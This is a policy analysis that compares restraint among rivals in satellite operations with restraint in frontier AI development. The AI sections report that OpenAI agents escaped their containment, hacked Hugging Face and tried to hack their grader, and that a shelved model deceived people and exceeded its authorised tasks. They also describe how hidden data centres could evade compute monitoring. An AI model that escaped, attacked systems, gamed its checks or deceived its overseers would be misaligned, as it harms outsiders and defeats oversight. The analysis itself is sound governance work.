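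SpaceX complained again two months later, in December 2025, after a Chinese rocket put nine spacecraft into orbit from Jiuquan and one of them passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite at an altitude of 560 km. IBTimes UK's *Starlink Executive Says China's Satellite Launch Lacked 'Coordination,' Risking Everyone in Space* reports that Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX vice president in charge of Starlink, said nobody had coordinated the launch with satellites already there. In Jiemian News' *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*, the launch company, CAS Space, replied that if the approach came about 48 hours after the satellites separated, its job was over and coordination was up to their operators. An executive of Emposat, which provided tracking and control for nearly all of the satellites, questioned the 200-metre figure because American trackers observe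 Chinese satellites from outside, and none of the three companies accepted responsibility for the coordination.

### Whether crowding has made contact routine

Crowding has increased the need for contact between satellite operators. ESA's analysis of close approaches, repeated each year since 2015, shows that in the lower part of low Earth orbit, more and more of them involve two working satellites, whose operators have to agree on which one moves. Higher up, the threat is still mostly debris, such as dead rocket stages, which have no operator to contact.

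SpaceX deals with most collision risks by moving its own satellites. They made about 207,000 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the company's report to the American regulator (SpaceX, 2026). SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million. The usual industry threshold is 1 in 10,000, so most of these manoeuvres were probably for risks that other operators would have accepted. Five of the ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often were Chinese. These five accounted for about 7,000 manoeuvres, or 3 per cent of the total. Four of the other five belonged to a single company, Satellogic.

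SpaceX has agreements with some operators. Typically, a satellite passing through Starlink's orbits is responsible for avoiding a collision while the approach is still some way off, and Starlink takes over closer to the time. Outside such agreements, other satellites moved out of Starlink's way fewer than 20 times in the six months. SpaceX did not say whether any of its partners were Chinese, but it said that Chinese and Russian operators often share neither their satellites' planned paths nor contact details. If SpaceX cannot reach an operator, it moves its own satellite.

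This arrangement prevents collisions, but it also gives safe passage to operators that never answer. By the payoff rule, SpaceX has good reason to dodge even when others do nothing, because it owns most of the satellites that a collision at those heights would threaten. The burden on SpaceX is rising, though. The company recorded 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Only about half of the operators of some 650 other manoeuvring satellites shared their paths, and trackers can lose a satellite for hours or days after it moves unexpectedly.

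Nicolls appealed to them to publish this information at the astronautical congress in Turkey in October 2026. Chinese and Russian organisations stood out among those not publishing it, but some American, European and Japanese ones were not doing so either, as Sayers (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle*. SpaceX has a commercial interest in the issue, since it also wants the American regulator to make competitors report as much as it does. Still, its complaint about missing data fits ESA's finding that more close approaches now need coordination.

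Secrecy probably explains some of the silence. One of the ten satellites that Starlink dodged most often belongs to China's Yaogan series, which Western analysts regard as military, and publishing its planned manoeuvres would let rivals know when it will be overhead. That reason does not apply to the commercial satellites among the ten. De Selding (2026), in *China, with recent ITU filings for 200,000+ satellites, calls for greater transparency*, reprinted a January 2026 editorial from the state-owned *China Daily* that called for more transparency and supported stronger international coordination in low orbits.

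Rivals therefore have more contact than they had in 2021, but it is not yet routine. The United States has regularly sent warnings to China for over a decade, while the known Chinese notices are few and recent. Two-way contact will become more necessary as China's constellations fill up. Unilateral dodging works badly when both fleets are large and move automatically, because an automatic system can stay on course for a rival only if it has received notice that the rival will move.

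### Sharing data through the UN

COPUOS set up an expert group in 2025 to work on sharing tracking data. The 2019 sustainability guidelines had already recommended such exchanges, so the group's task is mostly to put that recommendation into practice. Its draft of 12 June 2026 (Expert Group on Space Situational Awareness, 2026) contains two voluntary recommendations.

Under the first, operators would share a list of their satellites and contact details, including those of someone on duty at all hours. A state could instead name one national body to receive all messages. This would suit governments that want to control contact with foreigners and allow China and the United States to use the same contact list despite their different systems. A reliable contact list might have prevented the argument over unanswered emails in 2021.

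The second recommendation covers satellites' predicted paths, the uncertainty in those predictions, planned manoeuvres, size and ability to move. Its wording is much weaker, as operators would share the data "at their discretion" with partners they accept. The draft does not set a threshold for an emergency or say which satellite should move, the two points on which China and the United States disagreed most.

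The Secure World Foundation told COPUOS in June 2026 that the UN could keep the contact list, since it changes slowly, while faster platforms elsewhere handled manoeuvre plans. The United States is building one such platform, which began opening accounts to foreign governments in 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *SSA Coordination in Focus at 69th Session of UN COPUOS*. China might hesitate to depend on an American system for warnings about its own satellites, and the draft avoids that dispute by allowing national, regional and international systems to coexist. Space Intel Report found governments divided over the role of private companies, which operate most satellites and hold much of the data. The group works by consensus and plans to present consolidated recommendations in 2027.

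## Restraint so far among AI developers and governments

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, compete to build it, and some of the people who run them warn that it could cause a catastrophe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists loss of control over AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism among the main risks.

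Both dangers would harm rivals and bystanders as well as whoever caused them. Malicious software and engineered diseases spread across borders. If developers could not stop an AI system from pursuing goals they never intended, their competitors would be no safer than anyone else.

One incident has shown that the harm can fall on an outsider. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the environment meant to contain them. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Amodei adds that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task, and that they also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable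 group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

### The fear that a rival gets there first

Many people in the field think the greater danger is that the wrong country builds powerful AI first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in July 2024 that the world had to choose between a democratic and an authoritarian future for AI (Ma 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). Amodei holds a version of this view alongside the warnings about shared risk. According to The Decoder, an earlier Amodei essay called for a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains, deny adversaries access to them and tighten export controls on chips. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because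 authoritarian states must not get there first.

Some argue that slowing down alone is dangerous because a less scrupulous rival would take the lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present this reasoning as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) They argue that the reasoning fails because racing sacrifices some safety for speed, may bring smaller benefits than expected, and makes the other country more likely to race.

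The effect of one developer's restraint depends on why its rival is racing. If the rival will race at full speed regardless, holding back only changes who wins, but if it is racing largely because it expects to be left behind, holding back might slow both. The race also has more than two participants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns, and warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome for everyone.

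### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both fears in a simple model. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

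A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes the disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards rivals. A team with e = 0 does not care who wins, while one with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e to it. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now riskier, which costs it ε/n. It stops cutting when the two are equal:

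s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions.

If two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both took full precautions, each would win half the time and get 0.5 on average. But a team that cut its safety level, s, to 0.9 while its rival stayed at 1 would win 59.5 per cent of the time and get 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. Both teams therefore cut safety until they reach s = 0.5, where each gets 0.25. A further cut to 0.4 would bring a team only 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24. Both are now worse off than with full precautions, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

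The same formulas give the chance of disaster for other cases, all with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams increases the danger here because each team has a smaller chance of winning without cutting corners, and so has less to lose by cutting them. Enmity between teams also increases the danger, because losing to an enemy is worse.

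The effect of knowledge is less obvious. A team that knows nothing has to choose a middling level of safety. A team that knows it is weak takes much bigger risks, since it has little chance otherwise. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on its lead, Δ (delta). The runner-up can win only by dropping its own safety to Δ below the leader's, and it will do that if the leader takes more precautions than

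s = Δ/e

With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader can therefore raise its safety level only to 0.3 before the runner-up would overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception, shown in the table. At lower enmity, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength.

The danger falls as μ rises, because μ measures how much skill matters relative to corner-cutting. At μ = 2, two fully hostile teams take every precaution if neither knows its own or its rival's skill. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own skill, and 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's.

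The model leaves out laws, any possibility of agreeing to stop, and customers, who give a company some reason to be careful if they want reliable products. It also assumes that the first AI settles everything and that precautions always slow a team down. The model's percentages don't apply to real companies, but the direction of its effects is useful, and an experiment gives some support for what it predicts about fear. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but built up a risk of loss. What the opponent did, early habits and the fear of falling behind all pushed players towards unsafe choices, beyond their own taste for risk. The loss fell only on the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence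 of how people treat a shared danger.

### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitments were voluntary and set no penalty, and each company set its own threshold.

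Most of the large American signatories published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer uses its framework to name in advance the capabilities that would be too dangerous without strong safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use a biological weapon, and to say how it will test for them. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the key steps, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers compare how many succeed.

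At least two companies have since weakened their promises with competitors in mind. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The clause did not lower any safeguards at the time, but it made OpenAI's standards depend partly on those of its least careful rival.

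Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise and separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Time magazine that promises of this kind made little sense while competitors raced ahead. According to Time, the company still expected to delay development if it was leading the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also promised to publish regular risk reports.

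This is close to what the race model predicts for a team that can see its rivals. Defenders of the change can reply that a promise nobody else makes may hand the lead to a less careful company. That argument is reasonable, but even the least careful company can use it.

Some frameworks remain specific. SmarterX, a company that writes about AI in business, reports that one threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the rate of progress through automated research. OpenAI's framework requires the company to slow or stop work on systems it cannot safeguard, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI also monitored every step its GPT-6 Astra model took, including its written reasoning, and required an alignment test (a check on whether the model acts as its developers intend) before wide use inside the company.

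### Pauses and a shelved model

Calls for restraint grew in the summer and autumn of 2026, when AI began to do much of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies called for a slower pace. On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days earlier.

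Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI says that it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, and that it did so "at a real competitive cost".

Reuters reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Journal, the model deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised.

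This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer giving up something it had planned to sell, though how much it gave up is less clear. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap lasted a month or two, and businesses would not have wanted an agent that deceived them and exceeded its instructions. Under the payoff rule, OpenAI would have borne much of the harm itself. The episode is good evidence that a company will delay a faulty product under pressure, but weaker evidence that it would delay one that worked well and put outsiders at risk.

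### Outside evaluators and a White House accord

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access inside the companies to check that they kept their safety promises. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has begun working with evaluators. Altman said OpenAI would match this commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*).

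On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the White House's term for very advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it is voluntary and includes internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House is considering whether to make the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

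The accord covers how companies check their models but does not limit how capable those models may become. Audits can still matter a great deal, because companies are unlikely to trust one another's limits if nobody can confirm them. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes one market-leading developer as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but such an offer has little effect until someone can verify that they have.

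Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the companies should design the rules at all. Karpf accepts that commercial racing is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A slowdown that freezes every company's position benefits the leader most. This explains why a company further behind might hesitate to accept the proposal, but it does not make the proposal insincere or wrong.

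### The proposal to limit capability

In late November Pachocki suggested a yardstick for such limits, called perplexity, and published OpenAI's scores on it back to GPT-3.5. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability p to each word (or piece of a word) that actually comes next. Averaging −ln p over the whole passage gives the loss, L, and

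perplexity = e^L

where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the model gives one word a probability of 0.5 and the next 0.125, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs use this measure to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it, and called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make".

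Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Until somebody fills those gaps, the proposal expresses willingness to accept limits but does not restrain any lab.

Anthropic answered within the week. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures, offered to work on shared measures and raised three objections to limits based on loss. First, loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because it covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns from text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by being rewarded for good results. Second, the measure is easy to game.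 Third, a limit on it would push labs to put more effort into reinforcement learning.

Ivanov's estimate in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* suggests how much the objection matters. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models improved overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the leading labs' closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller in practice, since labs would work harder on improvements the cap didn't cover.

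The alternative, a limit on computing power, has its own weakness because labs keep learning to get more from the same chips. For this reason, one researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote that perplexity is a much better guide. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

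Publishing the scores also shows rivals where a lab stands, as Pachocki acknowledged. In the race model, this can make a close race more dangerous because the leader learns how small its lead is. But the model leaves out agreements, and a shared limit cannot work if labs keep their positions secret. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Whether openness helps therefore depends on whether a limit follows. So far, two labs have published their scores, but no shared limit exists.

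### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Competing companies that agree to slow down may be breaking American law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these, such as agreements between competitors on prices or output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition.

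Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, sharing information and pooling resources as forms of safety cooperation, and argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial work. Two labs that test each other's models still compete to sell them. A joint decision to hold back better models looks much more like an agreement to limit production, so, according to Lawfare, the antitrust problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

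Amodei had this in mind when he wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and he asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let the companies discuss safety. Altman said that safety work didn't need to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, about a week after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

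Public statements are weak evidence for such a claim, because American law generally requires proof of an agreement and lets companies respond to what rivals say publicly. But even a weak suit can lead a company's lawyers to advise against the next meeting. It may also influence how labs frame their proposals. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as a set of common limits that each lab could adopt on its own, which would be easier to defend in court than a joint contract.

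Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Under an exemption, companies could indeed use talks about the pace of new models to protect their profits. A second article in Lawfare proposes a milder remedy, in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission would issue guidance saying that they will judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. In December 2024, the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

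Antitrust law obstructs only private agreements, which the companies would not need if Congress set the limits by law. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for such a law, and Amodei's November outline includes speed limits meant to stop AI from improving itself without human control. OpenAI also wants to build voluntary standards immediately, with or without government support, so the antitrust question will matter until Congress acts.

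### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A law restricting AI development in the United States or China would leave the other country free to continue. The two governments have discussed AI at the highest level several times since 2024, but much of what they reportedly agreed appears only in one side's statements.

| Date | What the two governments are said to have agreed | Where it appears |
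|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts of the meeting by both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Written American announcement |
| November 2026 | The two countries need "joint guardrails" | Remark by President Trump |
| November 2026 | AI should stay "always under human control" | Chinese account of the talks |
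| November 2026 | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Remark by the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent |

The nuclear statement came from a meeting between Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in Lima. It is the firmest of the five because each government put it in writing, but it required very little of them. The United States had already said in 2022 that it would keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and neither government had any known plan to hand those decisions to a machine. There is no joint document and no way to check compliance, since neither country would let the other inspect how it commands its nuclear weapons.

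The announcement of September 2026 followed Xi's state visit to the United States. Amodei has welcomed the channel, which he describes as a hotline for reporting incidents. It could be useful in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, if AI agents from one country attacked computers in the other and the victims thought the attack was deliberate. But neither a hotline nor a dialogue limits what a country may build. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Altman and Pachocki want an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary.

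When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of guardrails but gave no details. Voice of America reported that the agreement Bessent described on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. The two governments may well have reached that agreement, since the Chinese phrase about human control suggests the same thing. But without a text neither can hold the other to it, and the wording doesn't specify whether a human has to approve each strike or only the general plan.

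The two governments continued to compete while they talked. On 19 November an American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Amodei urges Washington both to work with China on safety and to maintain export controls. By the formula for a race in which everyone knows everyone's strength, the leader's level of safety is s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between the rivals. The controls could therefore raise safety by lengthening the lead or lower it by deepening the enmity between the two countries, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

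## Which conditions carry over from orbit to AI

Writers on AI governance often look to nuclear history for precedents, but few look to space. In *Lessons from history*, Verity Harding (2020), a former head of policy at the AI company DeepMind, takes encouragement from the Outer Space Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1967 despite the Cold War. She counts its narrow scope as a strength because governments settled a few principles without waiting until they could foresee every problem. In a conversation with the BCG Henderson Institute, she also argues that the nuclear arms race is the wrong analogy for AI.

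Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends Intelsat, rather than the Manhattan Project, as a model for an international project to build AGI, because people would probably use AGI mainly for commerce. Intelsat was an international organisation, founded in 1964, that owned and ran a global system of communications satellites. The Soviet Union stayed out and set up a competing network, so Intelsat is a better guide to cooperation among allies than among rivals.

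The record on debris and anti-satellite tests is more direct evidence of whether rivals will hold back. It suggests seven conditions that might make restraint more likely.

### Harm that comes back to whoever causes it

Satellite owners take the most care when their own satellites are at risk. Constellation operators bring dead satellites down early, and American officers were careful about debris before any international guidelines existed. Russia is the main counterexample, since its 2021 anti-satellite test endangered its own military satellites and cosmonauts. The risk of harming itself seems to restrain a state only when it would suffer a large share of the harm and suffer it soon.

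If developers lost control of a powerful AI system, their own country would suffer along with others. Whether that restrains a government depends on how likely it thinks the disaster is. Such estimates matter little for a destructive anti-satellite test, which is certain to make debris. Suppose a government would gain 50 units from being first to build an AI system and lose 1,000 in a disaster. It does better by going ahead if it puts the chance of disaster below 5 per cent. Two governments facing these same stakes would make opposite choices if one put the chance at 2 per cent and the other at 10 per cent.

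A rival's plans can weaken the restraint further. Suppose the government puts the risk from its own system at 6 per cent, high enough that it would hold back if nobody else were building. But a rival is building a system that would carry a 4 per cent risk. If only the first system matters, as in the race model, finishing first adds just 2 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 20, so the government goes ahead. This does not happen in orbit, where one state's fragments add to another's rather than replacing them.

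Misuse is different because criminals could use a model made in one country against hospitals or banks in another, and the developer might bear little of the harm. A company's owners can also lose no more than they invested, while a disaster could cost everyone else far more. So this condition holds for loss of control if leaders take the danger seriously, but only weakly for misuse.

### Breaches that others can see and trace

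Harmful conduct in orbit is often easy to detect, but detection does not always deter it. Trackers linked the fragments of Cosmos 1408 to a Russian missile within hours, which Russia must have expected when it carried out the test. China leaves rocket stages where any good radar can find them. Operators do follow some rules that outsiders can hardly check, such as draining leftover fuel, because they give up little by doing so. Visibility probably matters most for rules that demand a large sacrifice, which a state will keep only if it can tell that its rivals are keeping them too.

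Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, list the ability to check compliance among the conditions that make arms control feasible. Formal inspections are not always necessary. The treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have none, and the first Soviet–American missile agreements relied on each side's own intelligence. AI is harder to check from outside because a weapon with advanced software can look the same as one without it, and its owner can change the software after the inspectors leave.

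Most proposals for checking AI agreements start with the hardware because it is easier to see than the software. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the inspection of computing power into three tasks: monitoring known sites, tracking every new chip, and finding any chips that a government has hidden. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need.

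Hidden data centres are the weak point in monitoring AI. Researchers measure computing power in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 AI chip. A site with 10,000 of these chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better, but governments may also hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million chips might have no traceable owner.

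Whether this is good enough depends on how much computing an agreement allows. Four of the proposals they review would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, and the limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a large training run might achieve a third of that. On those assumptions, a hidden site would reach each limit in about this time:

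| Chips at the site | How easy it is to find | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a container | 1 year | 10 years | 950 years |
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary commercial building | 5 weeks | 1 year | 95 years |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable, unless concealed | 3.5 days | 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 8 hours | 3.5 days | 1 year |

A government could secretly break the lowest limit in five weeks using a site that nobody would notice. It would need about 100,000 chips to break the highest limit within a year. The table somewhat overstates how easily inspectors could catch a violation, because several small sites can work together over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that groups of about 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run.

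The limits would also have to fall over time, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Lamberth and Scharre cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given score in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that pace, a limit would need to drop tenfold every two and a half years to block models of the same ability, and within several years the highest limit would be low enough for a small hidden site to exceed.

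Secret training runs are easier to detect on chips that a government has declared. The operator can list every job the chips have done, and inspectors can rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust. If the confirmed jobs account for nearly all the chips' running time, too little is left for a secret training run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of collecting the evidence: security features inside chips, taps on the cables between them, sensors that measure power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on the last three soon, although nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chooses loyal staff. The first three need much more research before they could withstand determined cheating.

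Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed one such device. It would sit on every line between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all the traffic, a short fingerprint that gives away none of the content but changes if the content changes. Inspectors keep the fingerprints and the operator keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick fingerprints at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility that checks them. If the operator has falsified a fraction p of its records, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability

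1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A proposed device is meant to stop an operator from secretly sending out the results of an undeclared run. Optical splitters let each side watch the device's signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. If one record in a thousand were falsified, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one. The device could not reveal a data centre that inspectors do not know about. Nobody has built it yet, but its designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months.

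**Safety tests.** A rival would want to know that a company released the same model it tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the test and the released model in a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, but today's chips may not withstand an attack by a well-funded state. Even if the result were authentic, it would be harder to establish that the test measures the danger, because the science of testing models is young.

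In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers an agreement that limits research as well as computing. Scher cites a finding that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work that used fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably detect projects that small. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and developers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Scher also notes that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them and reward whistleblowers. That advantage will shrink as AI systems do more of the research.

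With inspectors on site, the United States and China could learn a lot about each other's largest data centres but much less about small sites and research. Neither has agreed to admit the other's inspectors, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each would confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

### Restraint that costs little relative advantage

The orbital evidence is most consistent for the condition that restraint requires little sacrifice. Rocket makers drained fuel they no longer needed, and China moved its tests to missile targets, from which it learned nearly as much as it would have from a satellite. Most owners of heavy satellites at 800 km, where removal is expensive, leave them there. Little sacrifice does not guarantee agreement, though, since China would give up almost nothing by joining the test pledge and still refuses.

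Slowing AI development requires a greater sacrifice than restraint in orbit. A company that holds back a better model may lose customers, and its government may fear losing much more. OpenAI lost a month or two by dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, which is at the low end of what restraint could require.

Some safety work leaves a developer no worse off because it also improves the product. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. This makes harmful answers less likely and makes the model better at following instructions.

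Testing for dangerous abilities can have a similar side effect. Testers look for ways to get the most out of a model, and developers can use the same methods to improve its performance. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks. But a method for proving how much computing a training run used probably doesn't make models more capable.

Developers don't need an agreement to do safety work that improves their products, just as satellite operators don't need one to use low orbits that suit them. But developers will be reluctant to share this work, since their rivals' products would improve too. Work that improves only safety is easier to share, but it uses time and chips without attracting customers, so an agreement would make the most difference there.

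The United States faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. Methods for keeping AI agents inside a test environment might be suitable for sharing in the same way, but this approach does not suit limits on how capable a model may be, because they require the leader to give up what it is competing for.

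### Engineers who agree before diplomats bargain

Space agencies spent more than a decade sharing information about the causes of rocket explosions before they wrote common guidelines in 2002, which mostly described what their engineers already did. Expert agreement had less influence where weapons were involved, as with the American anti-satellite test of 1985.

AI researchers in rival countries already have a lot of contact. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than those from any other two countries. Since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. The American and Chinese governments both took part in an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version appeared in 2024.

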